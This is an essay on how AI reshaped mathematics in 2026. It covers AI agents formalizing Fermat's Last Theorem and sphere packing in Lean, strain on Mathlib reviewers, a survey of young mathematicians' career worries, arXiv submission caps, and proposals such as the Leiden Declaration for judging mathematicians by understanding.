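Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test how far this could go. The aim was to determine which laws imply which others, for operations that combine two items into one. Commutativity, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, is one such law, and associativity, (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*), is another. Commutativity does not imply associativity, and the game of rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winner when *x* plays *y*. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors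 is paper ◇ scissors, which is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock ◇ scissors, which is rock.

Tao chose the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times. Asking whether each one implies each of the others gives 22,028,942 questions. A single operation can answer many of them, because a law that it obeys cannot imply a law that it breaks. An operation that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 answers 459,400 questions. Volunteers, some of them from outside academic mathematics, searched for such operations by computer, ran automated provers and worked out the hardest cases by hand. By April 2025 they had answered every question and checked the answers in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true.

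People finished the project and also learned from it, since the hardest cases led them to new ways of constructing operations. But the project suited Lean unusually well because it broke up into millions of small questions. Participants hardly had to agree on definitions, since every question was about a single operation. Most of mathematics does not divide up so neatly, which is why Mathlib needs reviewers.

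Volunteers can divide the work on larger theorems using a blueprint, a document that breaks a proof into small statements so that each person can take one. Kevin Buzzard's team wrote a blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the sphere-packing team wrote one for its project.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Buzzard has a British government grant of £1 million to work on Fermat's Last Theorem from 2024 to 2029. His team is formalizing a modern proof. According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, Richard Taylor devised the strategy, using Buzzard's advice on what would be easy or hard in Lean. For the proof itself, Buzzard promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the proof.

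In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete formal proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents followed a 1995 account of the original argument, and people gave them only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise. Their first attempts failed because each agent lost track of what the others were doing. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had built. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of how statements depend on one another and describes each in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse them. DAPLab (2026) reports that the agents had duplicated one another's work without the map. Large groups of agents seem to need something like a shared library too.

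The agents also used libraries that people had written. To prove the theorem for every exponent from 3 upwards, it is enough to prove it for 4 and the odd primes, since a 15th power, for instance, is also a cube. Their main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. Four people had already formalized the theorem for "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so their work covers the smaller odd primes. Anthropic's technical account lists that work, Mathlib and Buzzard's project among the work the proof was built on.

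In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it", Buzzard congratulated the company. He said that mathematically its work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right and most number theorists were entirely sure. He said he still had work to do, because the additions to Mathlib were unfinished and he doubted that Anthropic would write a document to help people explore the modern proof. He was excited by the evidence that AI can formalize thousands of pages of hard mathematics, which he expects to make refereeing much less painful and to reveal which results "known to the experts" nobody has proved in print.

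Buzzard's own project had already made discoveries of that kind. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) lists holes in some old mathematics among the project's unexpected consequences. The best known was a false lemma from the 1960s that a standard theory in number theory relied on, though specialists were able to repair the theory.

In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said that AI-written formal proofs were now "robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later he and his six co-authors wrote that Anthropic's proof "probably has little ongoing value". These statements can both be true. The agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another, so the code can clearly support more code, but people may still find it inconvenient for any other purpose.

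### Sphere packing

The project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem began in 2024, when Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, met Viazovska in Lausanne. They opened it to volunteers in July 2025. Avigad recalls that several AI companies then asked for problems to test their systems on, and that the team welcomed AI-written code and revised it to meet the project's standards. Math Inc. contributed openly in November, then stopped communicating and used its AI agent, Gauss, to finish the proof in secret. Matt Ballard, a Mathlib maintainer, called this a "drive-by proving".

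The team worried about credit, since Gauss had relied on their planning and most of them were early in their careers. They worried even more that the company would declare the project finished, which would leave little reason to make the code reusable. In response, Math Inc. agreed to credit them and help improve the code. In April, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, called the result a significant milestone and the work with Gauss a "unique collaboration", and set out what remained to be done.

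By October Avigad and colleagues were much harsher. They wrote that Math Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project and that, beyond demonstrating its technology, it had contributed nothing to mathematics. They were not members of the team, which may explain part of the change in tone, but the team's own decision to discard the AI-generated code is stronger evidence than anyone's tone. The team had found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than rewriting it, so they threw it away and carried on, still with a lot of help from AI. They got an early check of the theorem, and Gauss went on to verify the 24-dimensional theorem without their help, but they lost the chance to finish the proof themselves and the time they spent on code they could not use.

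### What the code leaves out

Even a well-reviewed library does not contain everything mathematicians know about its theorems. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from probability. Variance measures how much a quantity varies, and its square root is the standard deviation. The variance of the sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give 5, because 9 + 16 = 25, just as a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of 5. Mathematicians use this picture to remember the theorem and to see when it applies, but a proof does not need it, and a formal library can leave it out.

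Dong and colleagues think people need the pictures and the detailed proofs in one place. They have built a prototype website for the Weil conjectures, a set of theorems about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Readers start with the overall strategy and can go down through several levels of detail. Until recently, writing in this layered way was too much work for most authors. Dong and colleagues expect AI to make it easier by filling in the details while people supply the story. Buzzard's promised document has a similar purpose.

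Other formalizers have long wanted libraries to explain mathematics as well as check proofs. In *Why formalize mathematics?*, Patrick Massot says that checking correctness is important but not the most compelling reason to formalize, and turns instead to how mathematicians explain things to one another. Farmer goes further in *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library* and would not require authors to prove every detail formally. This would make a library easier to write and perhaps to read, but it would also remove the check that lets strangers rely on one another's work.

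### Who will review it?

Mathlib's maintainers allow contributors to use AI, but the Lean community asks them to say which tools they used and how, and to understand and vouch for all the code they submit. In its guidelines, the community judged that, as of March 2026, AI-written code failed to meet Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may be out of date, although the sphere-packing team's experience with Gauss's code supports that judgment.

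Requiring contributors to understand their code protects the maintainers' time. In February 2026, Paris offered Mathlib a selection from about 28,800 lines written by a team of Claude agents (*Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, 2026). Paris was open about this and did not claim that the code was ready. Somebody still had to do most of the work, which was to decide which results were worth having and bring them up to standard.

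Disclosure can also be hard to define. According to a January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, some contributors to Lean projects were listing AI tools as co-authors. There, Alex Kontorovich asked whether code was still his own if he used Claude to look up theorem names and syntax and pasted in parts of its replies.

Software developers outside the Lean community have the same difficulty. In August 2026 the developers of the programming language Rust adopted rules for AI-generated code in their main repository. The rules apply to reviewers as well as authors (*rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, 2026). When Vincent (2026), in *code development with AI*, suggested a policy for the mathematics program SageMath, another developer replied that reviewing pull requests was more of a problem than producing them, whether a person or an AI had written them.

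Mathlib was short of reviewers before AI could write much useful Lean. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025, and by September there were nearly 2,000. Many reviewers are volunteers with teaching and other duties. In 11 days, Anthropic's agents produced more than five times as much code as Mathlib contains. Expert attention, not the writing of formal proofs, now limits the library's growth.

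One response is to store AI-written proofs separately. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a separate library called "merely true". It would accept any AI-generated theorem that Lean had checked, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. Axiom's division between StacksCore and StacksFrontier is similar, but it lets people move code between the two parts. Either arrangement would protect reviewers from a flood of requests. But if authors can import the unreviewed code they need, few may bother to improve it.

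AI systems can also do some of the reviewing, as linters already do in a simple way. And people may need to read much less code than machines write, as Luke Sernau's compact version of the Riemann proof suggests. Shortening a proof is easier to automate than choosing its definitions, though, because Lean can confirm that a shorter proof still works but cannot predict which definitions people will want later. Mathlib's reviewers make that judgment, and they teach newcomers to make it by explaining their decisions.

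## What does rapid problem solving do to mathematicians' training and cooperation?

Mathlib's reviewers can teach newcomers only if people keep entering mathematics and have reasons to share their work. Both depend on how the profession rewards people. For generations it has mostly rewarded them for proving theorems, which AI made much easier in 2026.

### Theorems as evidence of understanding

Hiring committees cannot directly observe how well a candidate understands mathematics, so they use the candidate's papers as a proxy. Until recently this worked fairly well, because almost nobody could prove a hard new theorem without understanding the subject, and many people had to invent a concept to do it. Bessis compares the solution of a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof that the solver has had a new idea.

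Doctorates have worked the same way. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a written conversation between two mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich describes the usual five years as two of courses and exams, two of research, and about nine months of writing. The thesis defence was easy because the thesis had already shown that the student had learned a lot of difficult mathematics.

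Judging mathematicians mainly by the problems they solve always had drawbacks. They got little credit for definitions or explanations, and G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, points out that whoever took the last step in solving a famous problem also got to judge the importance of all other mathematical work. This made sense only if people who were good at solving problems were also good at judging, teaching and posing questions.

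Credit for being first can also discourage useful work. Bessis had already left academia when he announced what he considers his best theorem, on the last slide of his last invited talk, and he never wrote down the proof. He had hoped a young mathematician would develop it into a theory, but he came to think that claiming the result had made this less likely, because nobody else would get much credit for writing it up.

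AI makes a proved theorem much weaker evidence about its author. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and the other generated entirely by AI. Only the first paper's author worked through the mathematics, but since readers cannot tell the papers apart, they can no longer assume that this author did the work.

### Bessis's prediction

In an essay subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", Bessis argues that AI could destroy the system that rewards mathematicians for theorems without affecting the purpose of mathematics, which is to help people understand. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* similarly distinguishes harm to careers from harm to the function of mathematics, and notes that each could happen without the other.

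Students are especially exposed because AI can solve many of the problems that supervisors choose for them, which are chosen because a reasonable strategy is already available. These problems draw on what Bessis calls the Overhang, the value that nobody has yet extracted from existing papers by connecting them. He found that his own most creative idea was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. A mathematician might read a few hundred papers in a career, while a model can train on nearly all of them. Bessis thinks most published research consists of making such connections, which partly serves to keep the research community in practice.

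He expected students to leave, funding to run out and postdocs to ask difficult questions before mathematics recovered in a changed form. That recovery depends on somebody funding mathematical understanding once proving a theorem no longer shows that someone has it.

### Who would pay for understanding?

People who need answers may not pay for understanding. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computing to solve the equations of a hot plasma if this sped up fusion power, even if nobody understood the solution for a century. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. An engineering company could buy a result like the plasma solution, but it has no obvious reason to pay anyone to explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

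Kontorovich and Thomas Koberda assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can do any mathematics that people and AI can do together, and that governments, charities and companies stop funding human research. Kontorovich still expects universities to employ mathematicians, because students will pay to study with human experts. He argues that people who can think deeply live richer lives, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do so, and that most people prefer to learn from other people.

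Much of this depends on people preferring human teachers. Kontorovich cites children's dislike of Zoom lessons during the pandemic and the failure of massive online courses. These examples show that people dislike learning from a screen, but they are weaker evidence about an AI tutor that answers questions patiently, and Koberda suspects a future system could be better company than most humans. There is also some evidence against this preference. Bessis cites Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who has seen tutoring requests and office-hour attendance fall sharply while students do very well on homework and much worse on exams.

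Koberda also fears that many universities could make the same mistake at once. Kontorovich replies that universities that keep their mathematics departments will do better and others will notice, although this could take decades. Koberda thinks that is long enough to break the chain of teachers and students, and that a community that had lost its experts might never recover them.

Even if Kontorovich is right, tuition may pay for the wrong expertise. Teaching most university students requires an understanding of calculus and algebra but not the ability to follow a chain of theta lifts, so a university could keep its teachers while cutting their time for research. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) points to other funding that might fill this gap. Donors have given endowments specifically for academic mathematics, which universities generally cannot spend on anything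 else, and society has long paid for pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge.

Their other argument compares expertise to a fire department. Nobody knows which mathematics will be needed in an emergency, and training an expert takes years, so society should keep a reserve of experts who are in practice. This is a good reason for governments to pay for mathematics, but they would have to value a benefit they cannot measure in advance. Theorems had been a convenient way to show funders that work was getting done.

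### What young mathematicians report

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected the best evidence so far on how early-career mathematicians are reacting to AI. They planned a small questionnaire within their department to support a letter about AI, but it spread to nearly 60 universities, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They published 268 anonymous responses on 29 October 2026 as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. The respondents, mostly in the United States, were graduate students and a smaller number of postdocs.

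The survey's most quoted question asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. Romero and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) give these other results, some of which cover only the people who answered that question:

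| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI make a tenure-track job harder or easier to get? | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Do you feel less or more motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more |
| Do you dislike or like using AI for research? | 55% dislike | 31% like |

Among respondents who described how they used AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors, and 54% to prove specific results. DeepTech reports that more than 60% paid for subscriptions themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents, or around 45 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. It attributes most of this spending to fear of falling behind.

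People chose whether to take part in the survey, and those who were worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. The three students say that the respondents do not represent all mathematicians. The career question asked only about the direction of the change, not its size, so someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 10% gave the same answer as someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 25%. The question also did not mention AI. Respondents who had just opened a survey about AI probably had it in mind, but concern about university budgets could explain some of their answers.

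Intentions are also weaker evidence than departures. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to. Even before AI, most people with doctorates in mathematics never became tenured professors. The survey does establish that many young mathematicians were discouraged before the largest shocks. Nearly all answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and all answered before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

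Older mathematicians have not always helped younger ones. Two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for Axiom, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine reports that the angry audience interrupted every slide with questions. Aougab is frustrated that some distinguished colleagues near the end of their careers can contemplate the end of professional mathematics so calmly, with little thought for people just starting theirs.

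### Secrecy and a flood of papers

Some of the survey's respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work for fear that colleagues would use AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem a group was still studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. These individual reports do not show how common the practice is. But they come from people who need to show results soon, and the dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes gave them a public example of what could happen.

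Mathematicians can still share credit when AI lets one of them finish first. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes working with collaborators on a calculation in the Monster, the largest sporadic group, when someone called Aluna finished it first. ChatGPT had produced a more intricate version of an existing algorithm, which the collaborators would have needed months to develop, and the computation took 43 hours. Aluna invited them to write a joint paper instead of publishing alone. When AI shortens the work, this kind of cooperation depends on people caring about more than being first.

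People may also avoid problems that they expect AI to solve. Aougab advises students to find out which calculations experts now expect AI to do, because colleagues may soon give little credit for them. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal proof, was so discouraged by the sphere-packing episode that he advised young people to work on "less shiny projects". Similar warnings kept students out of foliations while Thurston was solving the field's major problems. These examples don't show how many people have changed direction because of AI, and the evidence on how refereeing has changed is also mostly anecdotal.

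Researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post their work on the server arXiv before journals publish it. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's staff announced that from 1 October each person could submit only two papers a month. They called the cap a stopgap and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

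A cap like this limits the most prolific submitters but not the number of people who submit. The totals also cover every subject on the server, and a count of papers cannot show how many contain worthwhile mathematics. Martin (2026) takes a more direct approach, scoring papers from 0 to 21 for signs of AI-style writing, with 5 or more treated as apparent AI writing, and comparing the scores with what authors disclose. But the scores reflect a paper's prose, and a careful mathematician might use AI to polish a paper while a careless one rewrites a machine's proof by hand.

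In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin worries about results that never become papers. People have posted important AI-generated counterexamples on social media with no apparent intention of writing them up, leaving other mathematicians to check and explain them. The person who posts first gets the attention, while those who make the result usable get less credit, much as they did before AI.

### Judging people by conversation

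Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, both at MIT, describe the existing system as an "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first, attach their names to theorems, and turn the resulting citations into jobs and prizes. They argue that ownership means little if AI does most of the work, and propose that departments instead look for "intellectual agency", meaning broad and deep knowledge, sound judgment, independent vision and the ability to communicate.

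Committees would judge these qualities through talks, interviews and long conversations. Letters of recommendation would still count if the writers knew the candidates well. Etingof and Gerovitch would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as much as one proved without it, since the committee is assessing a mathematician, not the origin of a theorem.

Kontorovich also wants people to explain their work aloud and answer questions about it. He thinks it takes three to five years to absorb a deep piece of mathematics, but listeners at a job talk can tell within three to five minutes if the speaker hasn't. He already finds that his own graduate students who copy down an AI system's answer often cannot handle basic questions the following week.

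Similar conversations could replace some written examinations. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends asking students why a definition is natural, what goes wrong if one of a theorem's conditions is dropped, and how to repair a failed argument. For example, if a student has proved that multiplying two sums of two squares gives another sum of two squares, an examiner could ask whether the same holds for sums of three squares. A student who has only memorised the algebra might guess that it does, while one who understands why the Gaussian integers matter would suspect that it fails.

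Oral examinations take a lot of expert time. At twenty minutes each, a class of 200 needs almost 67 hours, not counting time to discuss grades. Conversation also brings back biases that written proofs had partly removed. Koberda warns that committees might reward native speakers for their eloquence, or let a few powerful people decide what counts as good taste. Kontorovich shares the concern but expects departments that choose badly to fall in the rankings. Even if they do, that would come too late to help the candidates they had rejected.

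The most serious objection to the reform may be that it could make favouritism easier. Under the old system, a correct proof of a hard theorem could earn respect for an unknown person with a strong accent and no famous supervisor. Bessis, who dislikes that system, grants that it made favouritism harder. If committees rely on personal contact instead, people at well-connected departments will have an advantage that a theorem could once overcome. Koberda suggests transparent standards and several evaluators, but neither he nor Kontorovich claims to have a full solution.

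### Learning with and without AI

Etingof and Gerovitch also propose changing the doctorate. Students would specialise later, read more widely and spend more time in seminars and at the blackboard. A thesis would not need to prove a new result, because its originality could lie in a question, method, connection or synthesis. This would protect a student whose problem AI solved in the fourth year, if future employers also valued such theses.

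They also describe a small research group in which students would learn to use AI critically:

1. A faculty member and students with a shared background meet to discuss a problem, and the students take notes.
2. The faculty member gives the notes to an AI system and asks for a response.
3. The group studies and checks the response, with different students taking different parts.
4. The students write the resulting ideas in a shared document, and revise it after comments from one another, the faculty member and the AI system.

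The group would judge its success by the mathematics it produced and by how much its members learned. The order matters because the students have to think before they see a machine's answer. Etingof and Gerovitch think the design could work from high school to graduate research, but it is a proposal, and they give no results from such groups. It would also need a faculty member with plenty of time for a few students, which may be hard to find outside wealthy departments.

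Etingof (2026) recommends that beginners working alone keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. Kontorovich compares AI to a forklift, which is sensible for loading a truck but pointless for lifting weights at the gym. Homework belongs in the gym, while solving a hard open problem is more like loading the truck. Koberda thinks the comparison makes the choice look too easy, because a student of mathematics has to get stronger and move the load at the same time. Students may need a supervisor to teach them to recognise which tasks to hand over.

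### The Leiden Declaration and the debates of 2026

Other mathematicians have tried to set common rules. About 60 people from ten countries attended a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A smaller group of mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars of mathematics then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

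Its drafters are concerned about unreliable proofs, missing citations, rewards for using AI for its own sake, and results that companies announce without a proper paper. They also fear that people will choose research questions because AI can handle them rather than because experts consider them important. They ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, make a real effort to credit earlier work, and take responsibility for every argument they publish. They want professional organisations to support research laboratories that are independent of industry, insist on peer-reviewed publication, and consider requiring a human description of the central argument in an AI-generated proof. They also want authors to be able to keep their work out of training data.

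A requirement to describe the argument would address the problem of unread proofs most directly. It would have delayed publication of Alpöge's proof by at least a week, the time Baiying Liu took to write an account, but everyone could still have cited the Lean-checked theorem. For a less famous result, perhaps nobody would write an account unless a journal required it. But the drafters have no power over companies. Four months after they asked mathematicians to keep publishing through peer review, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on its own.

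The Declaration also preserves more of the ownership culture than Etingof and Gerovitch would. It treats credit for named authors as one of the values behind fair judgments of merit, and it says credit must stay with humans. Etingof and Gerovitch think such credit is losing its meaning. A department could partly follow both by asking candidates to disclose their use of AI and judging them mainly on what they understand, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the theorems they list.

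AI was also a central subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Aougab recalls that Terence Tao began his recommendations there by asking what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Speakers in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), recorded live at the congress, discussed what mathematicians value about their work. Thurston raised much the same question in 1994, but the answer would now affect who gets hired.

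WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* describes an MIT panel in November at which Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the Declaration's drafters, said that being first should no longer matter and that mathematicians need other ways to assess understanding. Michael Hopkins of Harvard replied that people would still want to be pioneers. Kra suggested that they could be pioneers in explaining how a proof came about. But Hopkins had raised a real difficulty, because many people enter mathematics hoping to discover something, and explaining a machine's discovery may not satisfy them.

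### Refusing AI

Some mathematicians decline to use AI, and their colleagues call them "AI vegans". *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) argues for organised resistance. It proposes that departments ban AI from student work, reserve some jobs for people who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Mathematicians control these incentives, so they don't have to accept the ones companies create.

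Rewards for AI-free papers would be hard to enforce, because a committee cannot tell Hadari and Koberda's two identical papers apart. They might also tempt people to hide their use of AI, which would undermine the disclosure the Leiden drafters want. Reserved jobs are more practical if committees test candidates in person. Like craft apprenticeships, they could preserve skills that would otherwise disappear, but a department would have to believe those skills were worth paying for.

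People refuse to use AI for different reasons. One of the collaborations described in Monash Lens excluded it on ethical grounds, and the Leiden drafters mention its use in warfare and surveillance. Akshay Venkatesh, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, worries about losing direct contact with the mathematics. Alpöge's experience supports this worry to some extent. He conceived the strategy of his proof, but for some of its technical parts he could only paraphrase a summary that a machine had written. A mathematician might accept this for part of one proof but not want to work that way for a whole career.

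### More time and more people

AI can also save mathematicians time. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, uses it to prove and formalize theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and handle administration. Baker calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". That qualification matters because a senior mathematician has already learned the subject and no longer needs a job. Etingof and Gerovitch expect people with such help to explore many more areas, interpret machine results, and clear up errors and conflicting conventions in the old literature. Even *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* notes that people who wrote fewer papers would have more time to explain them to one another.

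AI could also open mathematics to people far from any expert. Kontorovich imagines someone in a public library in India learning very advanced mathematics by questioning an AI system, though he expects most people to need human company. Bessis compares AI to the samplers and sequencers that let musicians make new kinds of music without traditional training, and thinks young mathematicians may use it to survey whole fields quickly. An amateur's single prompt has already led to a proof of one of Erdős's problems. But getting a proof doesn't make someone part of a mathematical community, and a subscription costing 200 dollars a month is also a barrier.

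Swaminathan doubts that research mathematics will last as a profession outside elite departments. But a mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay thought that researchers at elite universities had more to fear, because colleagues elsewhere had always regarded teaching as an essential part of the job. Those colleagues may already do much of the work the reformers want to reward.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sees AI as another development in the history of mathematics. Computer algebra is one precedent. Aougab points out that it made routine some calculations that might once have counted as contributions to the field. Nobody seriously proposed that students stop learning to solve integrals, and mathematicians used the time they saved to ask different questions.

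After computer algebra, though, committees could still judge people by their theorems. They now have to judge people by their explanations, questions and definitions, which AI can also help produce, while students are already deciding whether to stay in mathematics.
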